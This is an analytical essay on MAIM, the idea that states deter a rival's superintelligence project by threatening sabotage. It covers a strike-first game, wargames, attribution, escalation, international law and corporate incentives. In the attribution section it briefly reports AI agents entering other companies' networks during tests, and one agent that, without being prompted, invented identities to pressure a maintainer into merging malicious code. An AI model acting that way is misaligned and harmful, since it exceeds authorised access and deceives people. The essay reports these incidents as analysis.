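A government that fears an attack on its project also has a reason to work in secret. Arnold expects extreme secrecy and intensive counter-espionage on both sides, as in the Cold War, when some botched spying missions nearly led to dangerous escalation. But a rival would expect a bid for dominance to be hidden and hurried, so a government that hides its work to avoid an attack can make one more likely.

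### A strike-first game

The following game shows how afraid a government must be before striking first makes sense. Two governments choose at the same time whether to wait or to strike. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | −5 |
| **Strike** | 2 | −2 |

Both governments do best if both wait. A government that strikes alone gets 2, because it damages its rival but loses trade and risks a wider conflict. The rival gets −5.

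If the chance that the rival strikes is *q*, the expected payoffs are:

Wait: 3(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 3 − 8*q*

Strike: 2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 2 − 4*q*

Waiting is better as long as *q* is below 25 per cent. Above that, even a government that wants peace does better by striking. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides wait and one in which both strike. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of choices from which no player gains by changing course alone. The game is a stag hunt, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the AI race.

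Small changes in the payoffs can move the limit a long way:

| Change to the game | Waiting is better while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Mutual waiting is worth 2.5 instead of 3 | 14% |
| The victim of a lone strike gets −2.5 instead of −5 | 67% |
| The victim always retaliates, so any attack leaves both at −2 | 100% |

If peace is worth less to both sides, perhaps because they spend it on constant alert, the limit falls to about 14 per cent, which makes the standoff more fragile. If a struck state loses only 2.5, because it has backup sites and can recover quickly, the limit rises to about 67 per cent. This supports proposals to make AI projects more resilient, such as Frelinger and Mueller's.

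The last row represents MAD. When retaliation is certain, striking first gives −2 whatever the rival does, while waiting gives 3 − 5*q*. Waiting is better unless the rival is certain to attack, in which case the two choices are equal. The game is stable because each side is confident that it can hit back after an attack.

Under MAIM, governments are meant to leave their AI projects exposed to attack, which has two opposite effects. It increases the loss from a successful attack, which makes each side quicker to strike. But it could also make peace more valuable, because neither side has to fear that the other will suddenly win. Suppose exposure raises the value of mutual waiting from 3 to 4. On its own, this raises the limit from 25 to 40 per cent. If exposure also worsens the victim's payoff from −5 to −8, the limit falls back to 25 per cent. Exposure is more likely to help if states can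 recover from an attack, or at least retaliate. A state that leaves its only good data centre open to attack, and keeps its cyber weapons there too, gives its rival the strongest incentive to strike.

The game can also illustrate Arnold's spiral with numbers. Suppose a government thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that its rival will attack because of a false alarm, roughly the alarm rate in the earlier intelligence example. It also thinks there is a separate 20 per cent chance that the rival has become frightened enough to strike first. Neither chance alone exceeds the 25 per cent limit, but together they make the chance of attack about 30 per cent (1 − 0.88 × 0.80), so the government strikes. If the rival has made the same calculation, both attack, although both would have preferred to wait.

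### Is there any stable outcome?

One critic argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium. In this view, superintelligence is like a jackpot, perhaps with an infinite payoff, while sabotage only delays or damages a project. Each side therefore does better by racing than by showing restraint, whatever its rival does, and attacking the rival is also more attractive than holding back.

The argument contradicts itself. If racing always beats every other choice, both governments will race and neither can gain by changing course alone, which is a Nash equilibrium, though a bad one. John Nash proved that every game with finite numbers of players and choices and finite payoffs has at least one equilibrium, if players may choose at random. His theorem doesn't cover infinite payoffs, but they make sensible choice impossible, because a 1 per cent chance of an infinite prize has the same expected value as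 a 99 per cent chance. A government would then have no reason to prefer a well-run project to one that would almost certainly fail.

The objection is more convincing when the prize is large but finite. Suppose a lone striker usually wins the race, so that striking alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Striking then gives 4 − 6*q*, which is better than the 3 − 8*q* from holding back, whatever the probability *q* that the other side strikes. This changes the game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only stable outcome is for both sides to attack.

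*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because the prospect of future retaliation often helps players cooperate. That prospect may help less when one round could decide all the later ones.

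In Root's model, cumulative dangers that both countries face, such as misuse and misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. In the strike-first game, a government that feared losing control of its own superintelligence would value a lone victory at less than 4. If the value fell below 3, mutual waiting would be stable again. In a RAND model, each state weighs the gains from reaching AGI first against risks that include conflict between great powers. The danger of war is then a reason not to speed up, which is how MAIM's supporters hope governments will see it.

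### What people do in exercises

These models assume payoffs, whereas exercises can show how people form their own judgements. In *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the future of AI, four teams typically play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), teams playing governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leading team from deploying a transformative AI system. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

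This supports the idea that the losing side has the stronger reason to attack. It also suggests that players can resort to force without learning about MAIM, since the developers published their findings the year before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

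Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously participants considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about threats to humanity favoured an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its lead. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a company's claims about AGI were true.

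Participants in another RAND exercise wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place before a crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). A government without these would find it harder to wait while it worked out what had happened.

Exercises like these are good at revealing which arguments persuade people and what information they lack, but they can't show how often real governments would attack. They are run only a few times, nobody dies if a player makes a mistake, and the designers decide how powerful AI becomes and how soon. In *Two Moonshots*, China's decisions were part of the scenario, so the exercise couldn't show two frightened governments reacting to each other. To test whether MAIM encourages first strikes, researchers would need live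 teams on both sides. They could give some pairs of teams an agreed escalation ladder and inspections, give other pairs only the ability to sabotage, and compare how often a team attacked first in each group.

### Would any race be just as dangerous?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to these warnings, as they do to the one about false alarms, that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

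They also reject a complaint by Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a state threatening to sabotage it is defending itself. That may be a sound moral argument, but it doesn't make the standoff safer, because in a security dilemma both sides believe they are acting in self-defence. The developer would say the same about protecting its project.

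They argue that talks about red lines, an escalation ladder and inspections would replace "unstructured preemption" with threats that follow known rules. They fear that the alternative is a secret race between heavily protected projects, in which a government that discovered how far behind it was might panic.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a state project to build superintelligence would give rivals good reason to threaten or use force before it was finished. A rival might judge that it could keep a limited attack from growing into a nuclear war. But Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should develop AI slowly and cooperatively; they do not recommend organising such threats. Barnett and Scher reject MAIM as too dangerous overall, but think it would probably be safer than an international arms race.

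Rules could help in the strike-first game. Inspections would reduce the chance of an attack based on a false alarm. An agreed escalation ladder would make the first attack less damaging, and if it halved the victim's loss from 5 to 2.5, the limit would rise from 25 to 67 per cent. Governments could get most of this benefit by adopting the rules without making threats. The threats are needed only if governments would not adopt the rules otherwise, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe they would not.

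Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a race in which governments already expect to attack each other, while Mazarr compares it with the situation he saw in early 2026, when neither government seemed to expect this. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition and didn't foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. In those conditions, a public threat to sabotage AI projects could introduce a fear that wasn't there before.

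*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons to doubt that governments would attack on their own. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless. But they might accept the risk of war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. Relying on leaders' complacency to prevent attacks is also dangerous, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence will ignore the danger of losing control of it.

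Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out variables that affect the risk. Patell and Guest place that paper's estimate at the low end of the debate and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed RAND's research in his newsletter, Import AI (2025). On whether the AI race makes war more likely, he wrote, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He saw a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world might make them more willing to attack, but not telling them seems irresponsible.

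MAIM's supporters face a version of the same choice, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that if governments come to fear a rival's superintelligence on their own, the chance of war is 40 per cent without MAIM and 20 per cent with it. If they would otherwise have stayed calm, the chance is zero without MAIM and 5 per cent with it, because the threats themselves cause alarm. If *b* is the chance that governments become fearful on their own, MAIM reduces the overall risk of war when 20*b* is greater than 5(1 − *b*), that is, when *b* is above 20 per cent.

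On these assumptions, MAIM lowers the risk of war if governments are reasonably likely to become frightened anyway. The case for it gets stronger as AI research approaches full automation, because governments then have more reason to be afraid even without MAIM's threats. But this assumes that MAIM's rules would halve the risk of war between fearful governments, and we would have no reason to expect that reduction from threats without the inspections, talks and agreed escalation ladder. The minimal forms of MAIM, which need no treaty, therefore offer the least protection against a first strike.

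The length of the standoff matters too. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 volume that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments can most easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. MAIM would prolong the period before AGI by several years, which would add to the danger if Kreps is right, unless inspections removed much of the uncertainty. But the extra years are worth having if Brundage is right and fear of sabotage doesn't make developers rush.

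## Would a limited attack on an AI project stay limited?

MAIM's supporters prefer hacking to missiles because a government may tolerate a spoiled training run more easily than a bombed building. Whether the conflict ends there depends largely on the victim, who has to work out what happened, who did it and what the attacker will do next.

### One attack, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese cyber unit believes an American company is about to let AI take over its research. The unit tampers with the company's main training run, hoping to delay the company by two months and warn Washington that worse could follow.

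The company's new model starts getting worse. Its engineers have seen this before and assume they made a mistake, so they go back to a saved copy and carry on, without knowing they have been warned. Officials in Beijing, who expected a pause, see the company working as hard as ever and may conclude that the Americans understood the warning and ignored it. The Chinese unit attacks again, more heavily.

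This time investigators find an intruder in the company's network. They can see some of the places the intruder reached, but not what the intruder was planning. Someone who could spoil a training run might also have copied the model or got into the local power company, so the investigators now have a long list of possible damage beyond the one failed run.

The president hears that China is probably responsible. The options include a private protest, sanctions, sabotage of a Chinese project and a missile strike. Restraint may be unpopular. Wildeford and Delaney point out that opponents could portray negotiating under such a threat as giving in to blackmail. The president chooses what looks like an equal response, and American hackers cut off the power to a Chinese data centre for a week.

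An American response meant to match a Chinese attack may not look equal in Beijing. China has fewer large data centres, so it loses more when one shuts down, and the power station that supplies a data centre might also supply a city or an air-defence base. If the Americans cut the power in response to what Chinese leaders regard as tampering with some software, those leaders have to decide whether the Americans have finished responding or have started a larger attack.

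A real misreading in 2026 involved the same two countries. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during that spring's war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had written it with a large language model, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and one of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". The forces stopped when officials found that the model had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

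That may exaggerate the danger. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and China was furious but did not fight. Still, in 2026 the mistake spread from one analyst's chatbot into plans for a military operation before anyone caught it. Officials had time to check where the claim came from, but a government that believed an intelligence recursion had begun might think it had less time.

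### Who did it?

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. Investigators compare the attacker's tools and methods with those of known groups, trace the computers involved, and check reports from their own spies.

The tools used in a cyberattack have become a poorer clue to who carried it out. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents with software that security specialists had designed to test defences. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same popular tool, so an investigator who recognises it can't tell which kind of attacker to look for. These attacks were easy to detect and exploited familiar weaknesses. A state trying to sabotage a training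 run quietly would probably work more carefully, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

Some attacks happen without anyone intending them. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed tests in which their software unexpectedly entered other companies' networks. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, according to Martin's earlier article, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a case in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute said nobody had prompted the deception.

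Hugging Face and OpenAI could settle their incident between themselves, as companies. If the agents had instead damaged a training run in Shanghai, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American AI company and suspected the American government. OpenAI could have explained that its software did this by accident, but the investigators would have had reason to doubt this, because a government that had ordered the attack would want the company to give the same explanation.

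The more ordinary hacking there is, the weaker an intruder's presence is as evidence of sabotage. In an invented example, foreign sabotage caused 50 of 1,000 serious training failures. Investigators find signs of an intruder in 40 of those 50 cases, and an unrelated intruder in 5 per cent of the other 950, or about 48. Sabotage therefore caused 40 of the 88 failures with an intruder, or about 45 per cent. If cheap AI tools raise the share with an unrelated intruder from 5 to 20 per cent, there are 190 such cases, and the proportion caused by sabotage falls to about 17 per cent. A government that relied on its experience from years with less hacking would blame its rivals too readily.

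### Can anonymous sabotage send a message?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter without attribution, but they also want early attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. To act on that signal, the victim has to know what provoked the attack and whom to ask about ending it.

Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a threat must also come with reassurance. The other side has to believe it can avoid punishment by complying. An anonymous saboteur can't offer that reassurance. If the company in the example stopped its research and its next training run failed because of a bug, it might think the attacks were continuing and see no point in complying.

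Lonergan also distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which aims to change behaviour that has already begun. Compellence can include limited force, but in the usual Western definition, deterrence has already failed once the attacker uses force. Sabotaging a project that is under way is therefore compellence, at least towards its owner. The owner has to stop under pressure, which is more humiliating than never starting.

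An attacker could stay silent in public and explain itself in private. Israel did not officially admit bombing Syria's reactor at al Kibar until 2018, more than ten years after the raid. Its silence made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating, because Syria did not have to answer a public boast. After a cyberattack, China could similarly send an envoy to Washington to say what it wanted. But this would tell the government most likely to retaliate who had attacked it, and someone may leak the conversation.

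A demonstration also partly weakens the threat, because the victim can shut the hackers out once it finds out how they got in. Lonergan notes that secrecy makes it especially hard to show an opponent what AI-enabled weapons can do. Greater speed and autonomy could make threats of punishment more believable, but the attacker will find it harder to reassure the victim if it can't call off its own AI agents after the victim agrees to stop.

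A government whose project is sabotaged may also not know whom to punish. Russia might sabotage an American project and leave evidence that pointed to China, hoping that the two leading countries would wreck each other's projects. If America always punished the most likely suspect, it would encourage this kind of deception. If it punished nobody without firm proof, careful saboteurs would have little to fear. This second policy would strengthen one part of MAIM, because a government is more likely to carry out sabotage if it doesn't expect to be caught. Poor attribution therefore makes covert sabotage easier to threaten, but it also makes the sabotage harder to explain and retaliation against the wrong country more likely.

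### Would a government take the risk?

A government that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival has to consider nuclear retaliation, however unlikely. Wildeford and Delaney call this the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility, because the threat of retaliation can deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a warning that a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response.

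The review's wording was broader. It said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure or on the systems that control nuclear forces. The 2022 review, under Joe Biden, referred to deterring "a narrow range" of non-nuclear strategic attacks. Neither review mentions AI data centres. An attack that blacked out several states would fit these descriptions much better than one that ruined a training run.

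China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which on its face rules out a nuclear response to any cyberattack. American planners do not rely completely on this promise, and China could retaliate in many other ways. Still, a Chinese leader thinking of sabotaging an American project would have to consider a vague nuclear warning from the United States, and China has declared no equivalent warning.

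How much risk of nuclear war a leader will accept depends on how bad they think it would be to lose the AI race. Say a government sees a 30 per cent chance of defeat if it does nothing, and thinks sabotage would cut that to 15 per cent. A leader who considers nuclear war ten times as bad as defeat should attack only if doing so adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. The limit rises to 15 points if the leader considers the two equally bad.

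MAIM's supporters expect leaders to hold something close to the second view, but Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Leaders are probably also more cautious than the calculation implies, because when they have to decide, domination is uncertain and some way off, while retaliation could come within days.

The victim's threat to retaliate has a similar weakness, because a delayed AI model hardly seems worth a nuclear war. Schelling's answer to this kind of problem was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Both governments can fear a nuclear war that neither intends, because each new step in a crisis makes an accident or a panicked decision more likely. This fear may keep an attack small or deter it altogether.

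Wildeford and Delaney observe that the public regards training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger of superintelligence, after which governments would find sabotage easy to justify at home and abroad. They may be right, but a government that had to act before the norms changed would be asking its citizens to risk a war over something most of them considered harmless.

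### Have cyberattacks led to wars?

Cyberattacks have rarely led to more serious conflict. In a 2014 study of 126 pairs of rival states, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict between only 20 pairs from 2001 to 2011, and it was mostly mild. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue that the nature of cyber operations helps limit escalation. Hackers need time to prepare an attack and can't be sure it will work, so a government often has no suitable cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate. The damage is also usually small enough for the victim to bear.

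People seem to judge cyberattacks less harshly than other attacks. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack with similar effects.

Stuxnet, the attack most like the sabotage MAIM describes, fits this pattern. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks on the websites of American banks, and for malware that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012. If these were revenge for Stuxnet, Iran retaliated with cyberattacks of its own, partly against an American ally. Governments have also used hacking instead of force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off airstrikes, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

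The exceptions tend to come from conflicts that were already violent. When Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, in May 2019, the two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes.

These studies are good evidence that one covert cyberattack on an AI company would probably not start a war, but weaker evidence about a campaign of such attacks. The states studied mostly stole information or caused temporary disruption, and few victims thought their survival was at stake. MAIM's supporters expect governments to believe that superintelligence does threaten their survival. Past victims may have shown restraint because the stakes were low, and if so, we can't assume that governments would show it after an attack meant to decide the AI race.

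Sabotage that only delays a project must also be repeated. If each attack had a 2 per cent chance of leading to open fighting, a campaign of 20 attacks would have about a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The risk per attack might fall as both sides learned what to expect from each other, or rise as the victim lost patience.

The record of deterrence in cyberspace is also mixed. Lonergan writes that great powers have struggled to stop one another from developing and using malicious cyber capabilities in general, but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular situations. By analogy, a government might have more success warning a rival not to use a finished AI system in a certain way than trying to stop its development. But waiting until the system is finished would be too late for someone who fears losing control of it.

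### Who would be breaking the law?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that sabotage can be a proportionate response. Modern international law rarely uses the phrase "act of war". The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, and recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

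Building a powerful technology is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found that international law limits a state's armaments only if the state has accepted the limit. By that reasoning, a government may build even an alarming AI system unless it has agreed by treaty not to. A missile strike on the system's data centre, however, would clearly be a use of force.

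Proponents of sabotage need a legal right to defend against attacks that have not happened yet. Many lawyers accept such a right when an attack is imminent, and usually trace it to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The threat from a superintelligence that may exist in a year, and that its owner may then misuse, falls well short of that standard. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

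Some lawyers and American administrations interpret "imminent" more loosely, and ask whether the threatened state will have another chance to defend itself. This interpretation is the best legal argument for MAIM, because a rival's superintelligence might remove every later chance. It still requires good evidence that the rival intends to attack and that nothing milder would work. Without those requirements, any state falling behind could claim a right to strike first, and so could the leader if it discovered preparations for sabotage.

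A state that fears an AI project's owner will lose control of it, even if the owner intends no harm, might also plead necessity, which excuses a normally unlawful act if it is the only way to prevent a grave and imminent disaster. International lawyers cite the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967 and began leaking oil towards the coast. After attempts to salvage it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no government protested. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck at sea, whereas a data centre stands on another country's soil, and necessity does not excuse aggression against a state.

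Quiet sabotage is harder to classify. Most lawyers would consider a cyberattack a use of force if it destroyed machines or killed people, as a bomb would. Corrupting a training run might cause no physical damage, so it might count only as unlawful interference. The victim could then take limited countermeasures but could not lawfully respond with force. Whether sabotage counts as force affects escalation because the United States has long held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, while the court in the Nicaragua case limited that right to the gravest uses of force. The United States might therefore claim a right to strike back when other governments thought it had none.

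MAIM also depends on announcing the threat in advance, which may itself be illegal. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court said that if using force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is unlawful too. The judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake. That uncertainty concerned which weapons a state may use in self-defence, not whether it may act before an attack, so it offers MAIM's supporters only limited encouragement.

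Once fighting begins, separate rules allow an attacker to strike only military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A company's data centre is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if the armed forces use it. Iran gave roughly this justification for attacking Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. A laboratory training a model that might one day design weapons is a doubtful target, because the advantage of destroying it is still speculative.

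Even when a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. The same building may hold hospital records, run payment systems and train a frontier model. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised AI infrastructure as one way to support MAIM, which would also make this judgement easier. Cutting off the electricity instead could also cause excessive harm if nearby hospitals share the supply.

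The data centre may also be in a country that has no part in the dispute. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. If China bombed an American company's site in the Emirates, it would also be using force against the Emirates, which could claim a right to self-defence and ask allies for help.

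## Can threats between states restrain AI built by private companies?

In a nuclear standoff, the government that receives a threat also controls the weapons. The leading AI projects belong to companies. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way and that powerful corporations are paying for them. For a foreign threat against a government to stop a company's project, five things have to happen:

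1. The rival makes its threat clear to the government.
2. The government believes the threat.
3. The government knows what its companies are doing.
4. It has the power to stop them.
5. It uses that power.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can sometimes deter a company without its government stepping in. Hackers can ruin a training run whoever owns the computers, and a company that expects this may hold back on its own. But sabotage probably only delays a project, so a rival might also have to threaten things like the national power grid. A company has little reason to weigh losing the grid against the value of its next model. Only its government can do that, so the less reliable sabotage is, the more deterrence depends on the government's control of the company.

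### From a foreign warning to a company's laboratory

Officials have to take AI seriously before they can believe that another country would risk a war over it. For the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. An official who leans towards the second view will probably treat a threat to attack a data centre as a bluff.

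The US government can find out more about American companies than the Chinese government can, but it still depends heavily on what they choose to report. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Government officials are unlikely to hear about a warning if the company's own managers dismiss it.

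Existing laws only partly fill the gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. The framework covers models that OpenAI releases, but only some of the risks from models it uses internally. An intelligence recursion would happen internally, perhaps months before the company released anything.

A threatened government also has to restrain every company that could build the AI its rival wants to prevent. If five developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying an order to stop, the chance that all five would obey would be only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

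### Who would pay for the damage?

Shareholders in AI companies would be the first to lose from a threat of sabotage. At the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's draft prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Much of that value depends on models that don't exist yet, so a believable threat could reduce it before any attack took place.

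A threat to sabotage a particular AI project might worry shareholders more than a warning about the whole of humanity. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The warning about humanity gives investors little reason to sell, because extinction would harm them whichever shares they owned. Sabotage might hit only one company, and investors could avoid it by moving their money to a competitor.

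Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while their country could lose much more. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a company if it succeeds, and there is an even chance of sabotage that would instead leave the company with a loss of 20. The company gains 40 on average, so managers acting for their shareholders would continue. But if the attack and the conflict that followed would cost everyone else in the country 150, the country as a whole would lose 35 on average.

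Insurance can widen this gap. In the same example, if an insurer paid 15 of the company's 20, the company's average gain would rise to 47.5, less the premium. Whether an insurer would pay depends partly on who carried out the attack. After the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because Western governments had blamed Russia and the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion didn't cover a cyberattack of this kind on a civilian company.

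That year Lloyd's of London began requiring its cyber insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function. A covert attack on one training run might fall below that threshold, and insurers would struggle to prove that a state was responsible. They might therefore have to pay for the damage, while the company would bear most of the cost of a missile strike. Insurers worried about either kind of attack would probably demand stronger protection at data centres, although MAIM's supporters want data centres to stay vulnerable.

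Customers would bear some of the losses too, because cloud contracts commonly excuse the provider from liability for acts of war. After the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, customers had to restore their own services elsewhere, and some lost data permanently.

A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre faces physical danger in return for jobs, investment and access to computing. It may have no say over which models the company trains there. It would also gain much less than the United States from an American victory in the AI race, so a rival might find it easier to frighten the host than to frighten Washington. The host could then cut off the site's electricity. Deterrence would then work without the American government doing anything, but only until the company moved the project home.

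### How would companies respond?

A company that expected sabotage could respond in at least four ways:

| Response | Cost to the company | Effect on the standoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | It may lose its lead to competitors | Does what the threat is meant to achieve |
| Harden its sites | Construction, security staff, slower research | Makes sabotage harder and may alarm rivals |
| Disperse the work | Spare computers and slower communication between them | Gives an attacker more targets to find and hit |
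| Seek state protection | Some loss of independence | Ties the project to the government and its armed forces |

Slowing down is the least attractive response unless competitors slow down too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work for two weeks. Anthropic replied that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had signed the joint letter Pacing the Frontier, but neither was stopping. A foreign threat against all American developers could make a joint slowdown easier, because each company would have the same reason to wait. The companies might still need the government's permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

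Companies will make considerable sacrifices for safety when they see the need themselves. OpenAI expects its new safety monitoring to use 20 per cent of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If research slowed in proportion, a year's work would take 15 months, but that delay would hardly satisfy a rival that wanted the work to stop.

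Hardening also keeps out criminals and competitors, and dispersal helps a company survive a fire or power failure at one site. Managers could justify both to shareholders without citing a threat from China. The threat of sabotage is therefore more likely to make companies protect their AI projects than to make them hold back.

### Can Washington stop its own companies?

The clearest test of federal influence in 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

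The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company then promised that by the end of the year it would set up its own safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Each company should have basic standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, and it will try to have independent board members meet to check its progress.

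These commitments could help the government learn what its companies are doing, because auditors may notice things that officials would miss. But the companies hire the auditors, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. None of the commitments lets the government order a company to stop training a model. Amazon did not sign, although its site with Anthropic at New Carlisle is the largest AI data centre by power capacity.

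The accord may be more useful for passing on a warning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. If China privately threatened an American project, the official responsible for assessing the threat would already be meeting the companies concerned.

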